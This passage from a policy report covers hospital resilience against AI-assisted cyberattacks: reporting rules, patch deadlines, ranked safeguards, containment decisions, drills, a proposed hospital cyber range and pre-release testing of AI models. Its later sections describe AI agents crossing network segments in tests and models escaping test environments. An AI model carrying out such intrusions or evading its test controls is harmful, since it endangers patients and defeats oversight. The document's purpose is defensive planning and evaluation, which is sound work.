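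To receive Medicare payments, US hospitals must have an emergency plan and generally hold two exercises a year. Official guidance counts cyberattacks among the emergencies, but a hospital can meet the exercise requirement by practising for a flood or a mass shooting. It does not have to show that it can run its wards for weeks without computers, as Irish hospitals were forced to.

The proposed 72-hour requirement would not guarantee this either. Hillel Yaffe needed weeks to restore its systems, and the HSE needed months. Even with a written procedure, staff cannot restore a laboratory system in three days if they first have to build a new network. The requirement would be more useful if hospitals had to show in a test that they could meet it.

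Rules also treat suppliers unevenly. HIPAA covers contractors that handle patient data, and the proposal would require them to notify hospitals within 24 hours of activating their emergency plans. A company that only ships pacemakers or blood bags may handle no patient data, in which case it would have no such duty under HIPAA, even if its outage forced hospitals to postpone surgery.

### Reporting harm to patients

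Reporting rules produce good counts of stolen records but not of injured patients. Health care organisations reported 804 large breaches to HHS in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people, according to Starks. That figure covers people whose data was exposed, so someone whose cancer treatment stopped for two weeks would count only if an intruder might also have seen their records.

The FDA requires makers, importers and hospitals to report certain problems with medical devices, while individual clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. These reports would cover a pump that gave an overdose, but would probably miss a death like the one linked to the Synnovis attack, where the problem was a late test result rather than a faulty device.

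A broader US reporting rule is nearly complete. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will require organisations in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, once CISA issues the detailed rule. CISA sent its final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, but it is still unsettled which organisations the rule will cover, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), a blog post from an email security company. CISA's 2024 draft covered hospitals with at least 100 beds, small rural hospitals with a special Medicare status, and makers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices.

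Reports filed within 72 hours can warn other hospitals, but they come too early to measure harm. In London, the hospital publicly confirmed the death a year after the attack. NIS2 requires a final report on an incident's severity and impact, normally within a month of the main notification. That report would be a natural place to record diverted ambulances and cancelled treatment, with an update once investigators had reviewed any deaths.

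### Are the deadlines fast enough?

None of the main deadlines for fixing or reporting a flaw matches the speed of the fastest AI-assisted attacks.

| Rule | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's 2016 guidance | 30 days for makers to tell users about a dangerous flaw and temporary protections, 60 days to supply a fix | Not binding |
| Section 524B | Makers must patch critical flaws "as soon as possible" | In force for newer devices |
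| HIPAA proposal | 15 days for hospitals to install a critical patch | Postponed |
| NIS2 | 24 hours for hospitals to give an early warning of a significant incident | In force where countries have adopted it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours for makers to report a flaw that attackers are using | In force, but excludes medical devices |

Suppose a flaw in a device becomes public on the day the manufacturer learns of it, and attackers can use it a day later. If the manufacturer takes 60 days to supply a patch and the hospital takes 15 to install it, the device is exposed for 74 days, even though both met their deadlines. If the researcher who found the flaw keeps it secret until the patch is ready, exposure falls to 14 days. But secrecy is riskier than it used to be, because another AI tool may find the same flaw.

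The FDA's guidance mainly offers makers relief from a reporting duty if they meet time limits of 30 to 60 days and certain other conditions. Medcrypt overstates this when it calls 30 to 60 days the standard that the FDA enforces. It also argues that makers should now aim to deliver fully tested patches within 24 hours. That may become possible for some software, but a 24-hour legal deadline would be dangerous for a ventilator if it led the maker to skip tests.

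A better rule would separate temporary protection from the permanent fix, as the FDA's guidance already does. But 30 days is too long to wait for advice on temporary protection when attackers may need only one day. A device maker could often tell hospitals within a day or two which connection to block, then take the time it needs to test the patch.

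## Which safeguards and tests should come first?

A hospital with little money should first make sure it can treat patients without its computers. Next it should strengthen its logins, restrict suppliers' remote access and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. The most urgent test is a timed drill that measures patient care during an outage, because any hospital can hold one without waiting for new technology.

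### How the safeguards rank

In past attacks, intruders got into the network and spread through it. Patients lost care after the intruders locked computers or staff switched them off. The ranking depends on which of these steps a safeguard stops, whether it still works against faster attackers, and whether a small hospital can afford it. Nobody has published a trial comparing these safeguards, so the ranking is a judgement based on past attacks, tests of AI agents and expert advice.

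| Rank | Safeguard | Where it breaks the chain | Against faster attackers | Cost for a small hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical continuity | Between lost computers and harmed patients | Works as well as before | Low, mostly staff time |
| 2 | Strong logins and limits on supplier access | At the break-in and as the intruder spreads | Works well, unless a flaw bypasses the login | Low |
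| 3 | Offline backups and rehearsed recovery | Shortens the outage | Works well if the backups are truly offline | Moderate |
| 4 | Segmentation and compensating controls | Between the break-in and the equipment | Slows attackers, but may not stop them | High, though a hospital can start small |
| 5 | Full equipment inventory | Nowhere by itself | Helps staff respond sooner | Moderate to high |

Governments mostly recommend familiar measures against AI-run attacks. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA says that tools such as ARTEX and Cairn let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but do not change their methods or the flaws they exploit. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has likewise seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but no new kinds of weakness.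 The MONAI Label attack is a partial exception, because the agents found a flaw that nobody had reported.

Hospitals don't need separate defences against AI-assisted attacks, but they have less time to fix the gaps in their existing ones. CISA gives no figures for how much any of its recommended measures reduces attacks, so its list is expert opinion. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that the FBI has its own six-step programme, Countershift, which its director publicised on 1 December.

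### Treating patients without computers

Clinical continuity ranks first because it helps no matter how the attacker got in. It also helps when the attack hits a supplier, as happened in London in 2024.

Ward staff need printed forms, drug charts and a way to look up allergies. *Simulating the overload of medical processes due to system failures* (Willing, Ebbers and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hospitals keep a copy of patients' latest information that staff can open without the network. A small hospital could keep this copy on a computer on each ward, with its own printer, and check every week that the copy is up to date.

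The ward also needs monitors that sound an alarm at the bedside and enough staff to hear it. Suppose one nurse normally watches 20 patients from a central station, but a nurse walking between beds can safely watch only five. Without the station, the ward needs three more nurses on every shift, and the hospital should know in advance where they will come from.

Some equipment depends on computers outside the hospital. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, MITRE, 2026) cites a ransomware attack on the cloud services of the radiotherapy equipment maker Elekta. The attack affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities. The paper suggests that makers design devices to keep working from locally stored data when the cloud is unavailable. A hospital can check this before buying a device by asking the salesperson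 to unplug the network cable during the demonstration.

Regional plans should settle which hospital will take stroke patients, who will read scans and how ambulance crews will hear about a diversion. The FDA points hospitals to a playbook for regional incidents that involve medical devices. MITRE's earlier work on legacy devices recommends mutual aid and considers the needs of rural hospitals, according to Industrial Cyber's *FDA-MITRE white paper prescribes next steps in managing legacy medical device cybersecurity*. Hospitals should check that they and their partners don't rely on the same laboratory or records company, because one attack could then disable them all.

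Thirty days is a reasonable minimum for a hospital's outage plan to cover. In Fierce Healthcare's *Is your hospital ready for a prolonged IT outage?*, William Walders of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, says the average clinical outage lasts 28 days. Some will last longer, and Ireland's took more than four months to clear completely. Australia asks operators of critical infrastructure in general to be able to run vital systems in isolation for three months, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

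The evidence for continuity planning comes from individual attacks. Hillel Yaffe's experience shows that workarounds can keep urgent care going, but no study has shown that hospitals with better plans have fewer deaths.

### Strong logins and limits on supplier access

Stolen passwords were one of the main ways into health care networks in 2025, so a second login step blocks a common route. The head of Change Healthcare's parent company told Congress that attackers used a stolen password in 2024 to enter Change Healthcare through a remote access portal that had no second step.

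CISA recommends login methods that resist phishing, such as a physical key that works only with the real website. If a nurse types a password into a fake page, an attacker's AI agent can try that password on a hundred systems in minutes, but the attacker still lacks the key.

A hospital should start by protecting administrators' accounts and logins from outside the building. Giving 300 staff two security keys each would cost $18,000, assuming $30 a key. Logins on the wards have to be quick. Preuveneers told Zorz that people work around controls that get in their way, and that the most effective clinical security is part of the normal workflow. Staff can tap a badge in a second or two, but they can't realistically type a code from a phone during a resuscitation.

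Suppliers' connections need the same care. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) asks operators to take operational technology off the public internet and to reconsider the risks they accept when they or their contractors use remote access. A hospital could keep each supplier's connection closed until a named employee opens it for a repair, and have it close automatically a few hours later. This costs little, but someone must be available to open the connection when a scanner fails at night.

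Programs have logins too, and attackers steal them. The FBI advises replacing programs' permanent logins with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. Old hospital software may not support this, so a small hospital should first delete the logins that nothing uses any more.

Strong logins would not have stopped the HSE employee from opening the malicious spreadsheet, although they might have made it harder for the attackers to take over administrators' accounts afterwards. They also don't help when a flaw lets an intruder skip the login.

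### Offline backups and rehearsed recovery

A backup helps only if the attacker cannot delete or encrypt it. The HSE recovered with the help of a decryption key from its attackers, but other hospitals should not count on getting one. JadePuffer's agent, for example, never saved its key.

The break-in at ConnectWise's backup service shows that using a cloud backup company is not enough. Hospitals should keep at least one copy offline, where an intruder cannot reach it with a stolen administrator password. The FBI also advises allowing access to backup control software only from trusted networks.

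Rehearsing recovery shows how long it will take. Suppose a hospital has 200 servers and finds in a test that its staff can restore ten a day, so full recovery would take 20 days. If 15 of those servers run the laboratory, the pharmacy and the login system, staff could restore them first, in a day and a half. To do that, they would need a list of which servers to prioritise, which the HSE did not have.

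Outside help may also be slow to arrive. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that operators will compete for suppliers and incident responders in a crisis. If AI agents attack several hospitals in the same week, those that can restore their laboratories without a consultant will be much better off.

Evidence from past attacks strongly supports this safeguard, although nobody has measured how many days of downtime a yearly rehearsal saves. Most hospitals can afford offline storage for their most important systems but not a test that restores everything, so a small hospital might restore one critical system every three months.

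### Segmentation for devices that cannot be patched

Segmentation would probably have limited the attackers' spread between Irish hospitals in 2021. It ranks fourth because it takes constant work to maintain and because AI agents crossed between network sections in both AISI's and Booz Allen's tests. However, nobody was trying to stop the agents in those tests, and segmentation is more useful when a security team can use the delay it creates to respond.

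Two networks can look separate and still depend on each other. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance on isolating operational technology, lists common hidden links such as shared login servers, storage, backups and clocks. If the pump server checks passwords with the office login server, losing the office network may eventually lock staff out of it too. The agencies add that nobody should be able to control backup generators from a less critical network.

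A hospital can isolate its five most dangerous devices before it redesigns the whole network. To help choose them, it can use the FBI's advice to remove weaknesses on the path to critical systems before working down a list of severity scores. For example, a medium-rated flaw on the computer that links the office network to the monitors may deserve attention before a flaw rated critical in a waiting-room television.

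### An equipment inventory

Hospitals need an inventory of their devices to find those with a flaw, as they discovered when they searched for vulnerable copies of Java. Experts almost unanimously recommend an inventory, although it doesn't stop an attack and no one has measured its effect on patients.

Listing 44,000 devices could take a small security team months. The Australian guidance starts with the minimum set of systems that an operator needs to deliver its critical service, which a hospital can list on a few pages. For each system, the hospital should record the connections, the owner, an emergency phone number and how long care can continue without it. It should make this short list before doing any other work, even though the full inventory ranks last. Staff should keep a printed copy.

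### When containing an attack could harm patients

The FBI and CISA differ on who should contain a fast attack. The FBI wants core steps, such as blocking stolen logins and isolating affected computers, to run automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards. CISA advises organisations to name people who will carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions". Neither agency wrote its advice specifically for hospitals, where disconnecting the wrong computer can harm a patient within minutes.

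Whether to isolate a device automatically depends on how often alerts are right and how much harm a disconnection causes. If one alert in ten is real, automatic isolation is worthwhile only when acting at once in a real attack prevents more than ten times the harm caused by each disconnection. Office laptops easily meet that test, because nine people lose an hour's work and the tenth disconnection may save the hospital's network. Automatic isolation probably isn't worthwhile for a central monitoring station, because each false alarm would leave 20 patients unwatched.

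The following division is a proposal, which each hospital would have to adapt and test.

| System | Could happen automatically | Needs a person's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Office computers | Disconnect the affected machine | Reconnect it |
| Staff logins | Block a stolen login, while a separate emergency login still works | Block a whole department |
| Suppliers' remote access | Close repair connections | Close a link that carries care, such as scans sent to outside radiologists |
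| Link between office and device networks | Cut it, if a test has shown that the devices keep working | Cut an untested link |
| Laboratory system and image archive | Block unfamiliar outside connections | Disconnect the system from the wards |
| Central monitoring station | Send an urgent alert | Disconnect it once staff are at the bedsides |
| Pumps and ventilators in use | Send an urgent alert | Disconnect them from the network once staff have confirmed that treatment will continue |
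| Operating theatre ventilation | Block remote commands, if local control works | Change the airflow or close the theatre |

The best place to cut a hospital's network is usually around a ward, so that the network inside the ward keeps working. Bedside monitors can then still reach the central station, but an intruder in the office network can't reach the monitors or the station. This works only if the ward doesn't need the office network for logins or anything else.

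The hospital should name a senior clinician on every shift to make the decisions in the right-hand column, with a security specialist on call to explain the threat. It could allow ten minutes for an answer, and agree in advance what happens to each system if nobody responds. Some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours, so a ten-minute wait would use more than a twentieth of that time. This delay is usually acceptable if the alert comes early. If files are already being encrypted when the first alert comes, the hospital could lose the laboratory system by waiting.

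An intruder who can set off false alerts could use automatic containment to make a hospital disconnect its own systems. The automatic steps should therefore follow fixed rules and stop after a set number of disconnections until a person approves more. The FBI also advises that an AI tool that reads outside material, such as emails, should be unable to change system settings without human approval. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) cautions that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers.

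#### Isolating in stages

The Australian guidance recommends isolating systems in stages and deciding in advance what will trigger each stage. In its example, an electricity company first stops remote workers from reaching its equipment, then cuts the links between office and equipment networks, and finally isolates vital systems completely. A hospital could begin by closing suppliers' repair connections when the FBI warns of an active campaign, and cut the link to its office network only when it detects an intruder.

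In an AHA (2026) announcement, John Riggi called CISA's version of this programme "excellent and timely guidance" for hospitals. However, hospitals depend on outside radiologists, laboratories and cloud records far more than a power station does, so complete isolation will often delay treatment. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026) notes that isolated systems can also miss patches and that outside specialists see less of what is happening on them.

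The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing one or a few may miss a shared dependency. In a hospital, an unannounced test of everything would be dangerous. Staff could test one ward at a time during a quiet period, with extra nurses at the bedsides, and disconnect several wards together only after each has passed.

### How long can a trauma team do without its CT scanner?

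Willing and colleagues built a computer simulation that can help set these time limits. It covers the emergency trauma room at the university hospital in Münster, Germany, from a patient's arrival to surgery or intensive care. The model has 26 tasks, each using staff, equipment and time. If a scanner is out of use, patients queue for it.

The researchers started with records of 3,044 patients from 2009 to 2018 and formed six groups with similar injuries, averaging 47 records each. Each simulation sent 12 patients through the trauma room. Patients treated one at a time with no shortages took an average of 69 minutes.

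| CT scanner out of use for | Increase in treatment time |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Less than 10% |
| 120 minutes | 47% |
| 230 minutes | Up to 128% |

The two-hour outage would add about 33 minutes to the 69-minute average, and the longest outage would add up to 89. The longest outage could therefore be about as bad as the researchers' mass-casualty scenario, in which the same number of patients arrived in two waves and took an average of 159 minutes. Willing and colleagues judged that a 128% delay would most probably harm patients, but they measured time, not injuries or deaths.

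For a hospital like this one, half an hour would be a sensible limit for keeping the scanner disconnected while specialists check it. After that, the clinician in charge should decide whether to reconnect it, use it without the network or send ambulances elsewhere. The clinician may need to decide sooner if several badly injured patients are on their way, because the simulation gives an average and one patient with internal bleeding may not be able to wait 30 minutes.

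Other hospitals should not copy the numbers. The model covers one unusually standardised process, staff often wrote down the times after treatment, and real teams changed the order of tasks to suit the patient. It also assumes that a disconnected scanner is useless, although some can still take pictures that a radiologist can read at the machine.

In the same model, running the scanner at 80% efficiency made little difference overall, but delays grew quickly below that. If a scan normally takes 20 minutes, 80% efficiency would mean about 25, so a security login that adds ten seconds is harmless. The paper also cites research that found quality of care fell at hospitals after they added security measures in response to a data breach. Hospitals should therefore time any new login step in the emergency department before introducing it everywhere.

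### Timed downtime drills

Drills should come before other tests because they could improve care immediately. In May 2026, the American Hospital Association (AHA) and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary programme called Cyber Resilience Readiness. According to the AHA (2026), it assesses whether a hospital could keep patients safe through an outage of 30 days or longer, how its leaders and clinicians would coordinate, and how well it has prepared its staff. Hospitals start with a free self-assessment and can have experts review it. Healthcare Innovation's *Enhancing Hospital Cyber Resilience* also mentions an upcoming certification.

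The programme addresses the right problem, but no published results show that participating hospitals treat patients better during an outage. A hospital may also overrate itself in a self-assessment. For example, managers may believe that every ward has paper drug charts, while a drill would reveal that the night staff can't find them.

In a useful drill, staff would work without computers on simulated patients while observers time them. The measures should be clinical:

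- minutes from taking blood to a doctor knowing a dangerous result
- minutes from a CT scan to a decision about surgery
- drug errors and missed allergies
- how often someone checks each patient who would normally be on central monitoring.

Suppose a dangerous potassium result normally reaches the doctor in 45 minutes but takes three hours when staff use paper. The hospital should then buy a small analyser for the emergency department, hire runners or plan to divert ambulances sooner. If the result takes only 50 minutes using paper, the hospital can spend the money elsewhere.

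Hospitals learn little from a four-hour drill about the third week of an outage, when staff are exhausted. They could include one full night shift in the drill and use the results to estimate how many extra staff they would need for 30 days. To learn whether drills work, a health system with 20 hospitals could randomly choose ten to start first, then test all 20 without notice six months later. If the ten that had practised were no faster or safer than the others, the system should change the training before paying for more of it.

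The main danger of a drill is that it could harm real patients, so a senior clinician should be able to stop it at any moment. Details of what failed could also help an extortionist choose a target. Hospitals can tell each other how long they took and what solutions they found without publishing which ward could not cope.

### Routine reporting of patient harm

The FBI's Andrew Bailey described the delays that follow cyberattacks on hospitals as "physical harm to patients" in a conversation with Riggi reported by the AHA. Existing reporting rules mostly cover stolen records, device faults or the attack itself. Straw's CIPHER dataset relies on studies and Reddit posts.

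A routine report could be short. Within a month, the hospital would list which systems failed and for how long, how many ambulances it diverted, which treatments it delayed and any deaths under review. It would update the report after a year to include harms that take longer to appear, such as cancers found late. Investigators would add how fast the intruder moved and any evidence that the intruder used AI.

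The findings could change the order of the safeguards. If 50 reports showed that most serious harm followed the loss of laboratory results, hospitals should restore the laboratory before patient records and spend more on backup testing. If most of it occurred at neighbouring hospitals, governments should put more money into regional capacity.

Hospitals will withhold information if their reports can be used against them in court or prompt the attackers to return. An independent body, like those that investigate air accidents, could receive the reports in confidence and publish combined figures after the hospitals have recovered. It would also need to leave out small counts, since "one death at a 24-bed hospital" identifies the patient to people in the town.

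### A cyber range that behaves like a hospital

No public test has yet pitted current AI agents against a hospital network with real medical devices and defenders who respond. Existing cyber ranges use company networks or industrial equipment, and work on medical devices mostly tests them one at a time.

The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC) published a guide to that kind of testing in June 2026. Device makers and FDA specialists worked on it. It covers how to decide what to test, choose testers, run authorised mock attacks, fix the problems found and report them to regulators and customers. The guide is not binding and does not represent FDA policy. It should make tests of different devices easier to compare. However, a pump that passes a bench test might still fail when its server goes down or when an agent floods the ward's network with traffic.

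Cloud services are another gap. Chase and colleagues explain that makers may struggle to run mock attacks on a cloud provider's systems, because the provider controls them and sets the rules. A hospital range would need its own copy of those services or the provider's permission.

The range should include old scanners, several models of pump, a laboratory system and a building controller, with a security team as small as a real hospital's. Testers would run the same AI agent many times, changing one safeguard at a time. If the agent disabled the monitors in nine of ten runs on an unsegmented network and two of ten on a segmented one, the difference would be unlikely to be chance, and segmentation should move up the ranking. A drop from six to four could easily be chance, so testers would need many more runs. They should also count how often the agent crashes a device by accident.

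The devices, staff and building for a test range would cost far more than the AI usage, so a government or a group of hospitals should pay for one range that everyone can use. Retired equipment would keep the cost down and would be suitable, since many hospitals still use the same models.

To limit misuse, testers should keep the range off the internet, use no real patient data and report flaws to device makers first. They can publish success rates and the safeguards that helped, but not the routes the agents took.

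### Testing AI models before release

AI developers and government institutes already test new models for hacking ability, but their published tests of operational technology do not include medical devices. In October 2026, agencies led by CISA and the NSA issued voluntary guidance recommending independent testing of frontier models and stronger barriers to stop a model from escaping its test environment (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

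A health-sector test would start the model on an office computer in a simulated hospital and measure whether it could reach a pump server, disable a ward's monitors or change a ventilation setting. Testers should give the model a large budget, since tests with small budgets understate what models can do. They should also run the test with the model's safeguards on and off to measure how much those safeguards protect hospitals.

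Before testing, the developer should commit to how each result would affect the model's release. If the model reliably disabled devices that earlier models could not, the developer could give access only to vetted defenders at first and warn device makers before a wider release. If it succeeded only with safeguards off, the developer might still offer it as an online service with close monitoring, but releasing the model's weights would be much riskier because users could remove the safeguards. A model that failed despite a large budget would not need special restrictions to protect hospitals, though attackers could still use it to lock hospitals' office computers.

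A good set of tasks for these tests would also be a guide to attacking hospitals, so only a small group of approved testers should hold them, and they should work in an isolated environment. The testers could put invented flaws into simulated devices, so that a leak would not reveal flaws in equipment that hospitals use. Invented flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so testers should check a few results against real devices in the hospital range.
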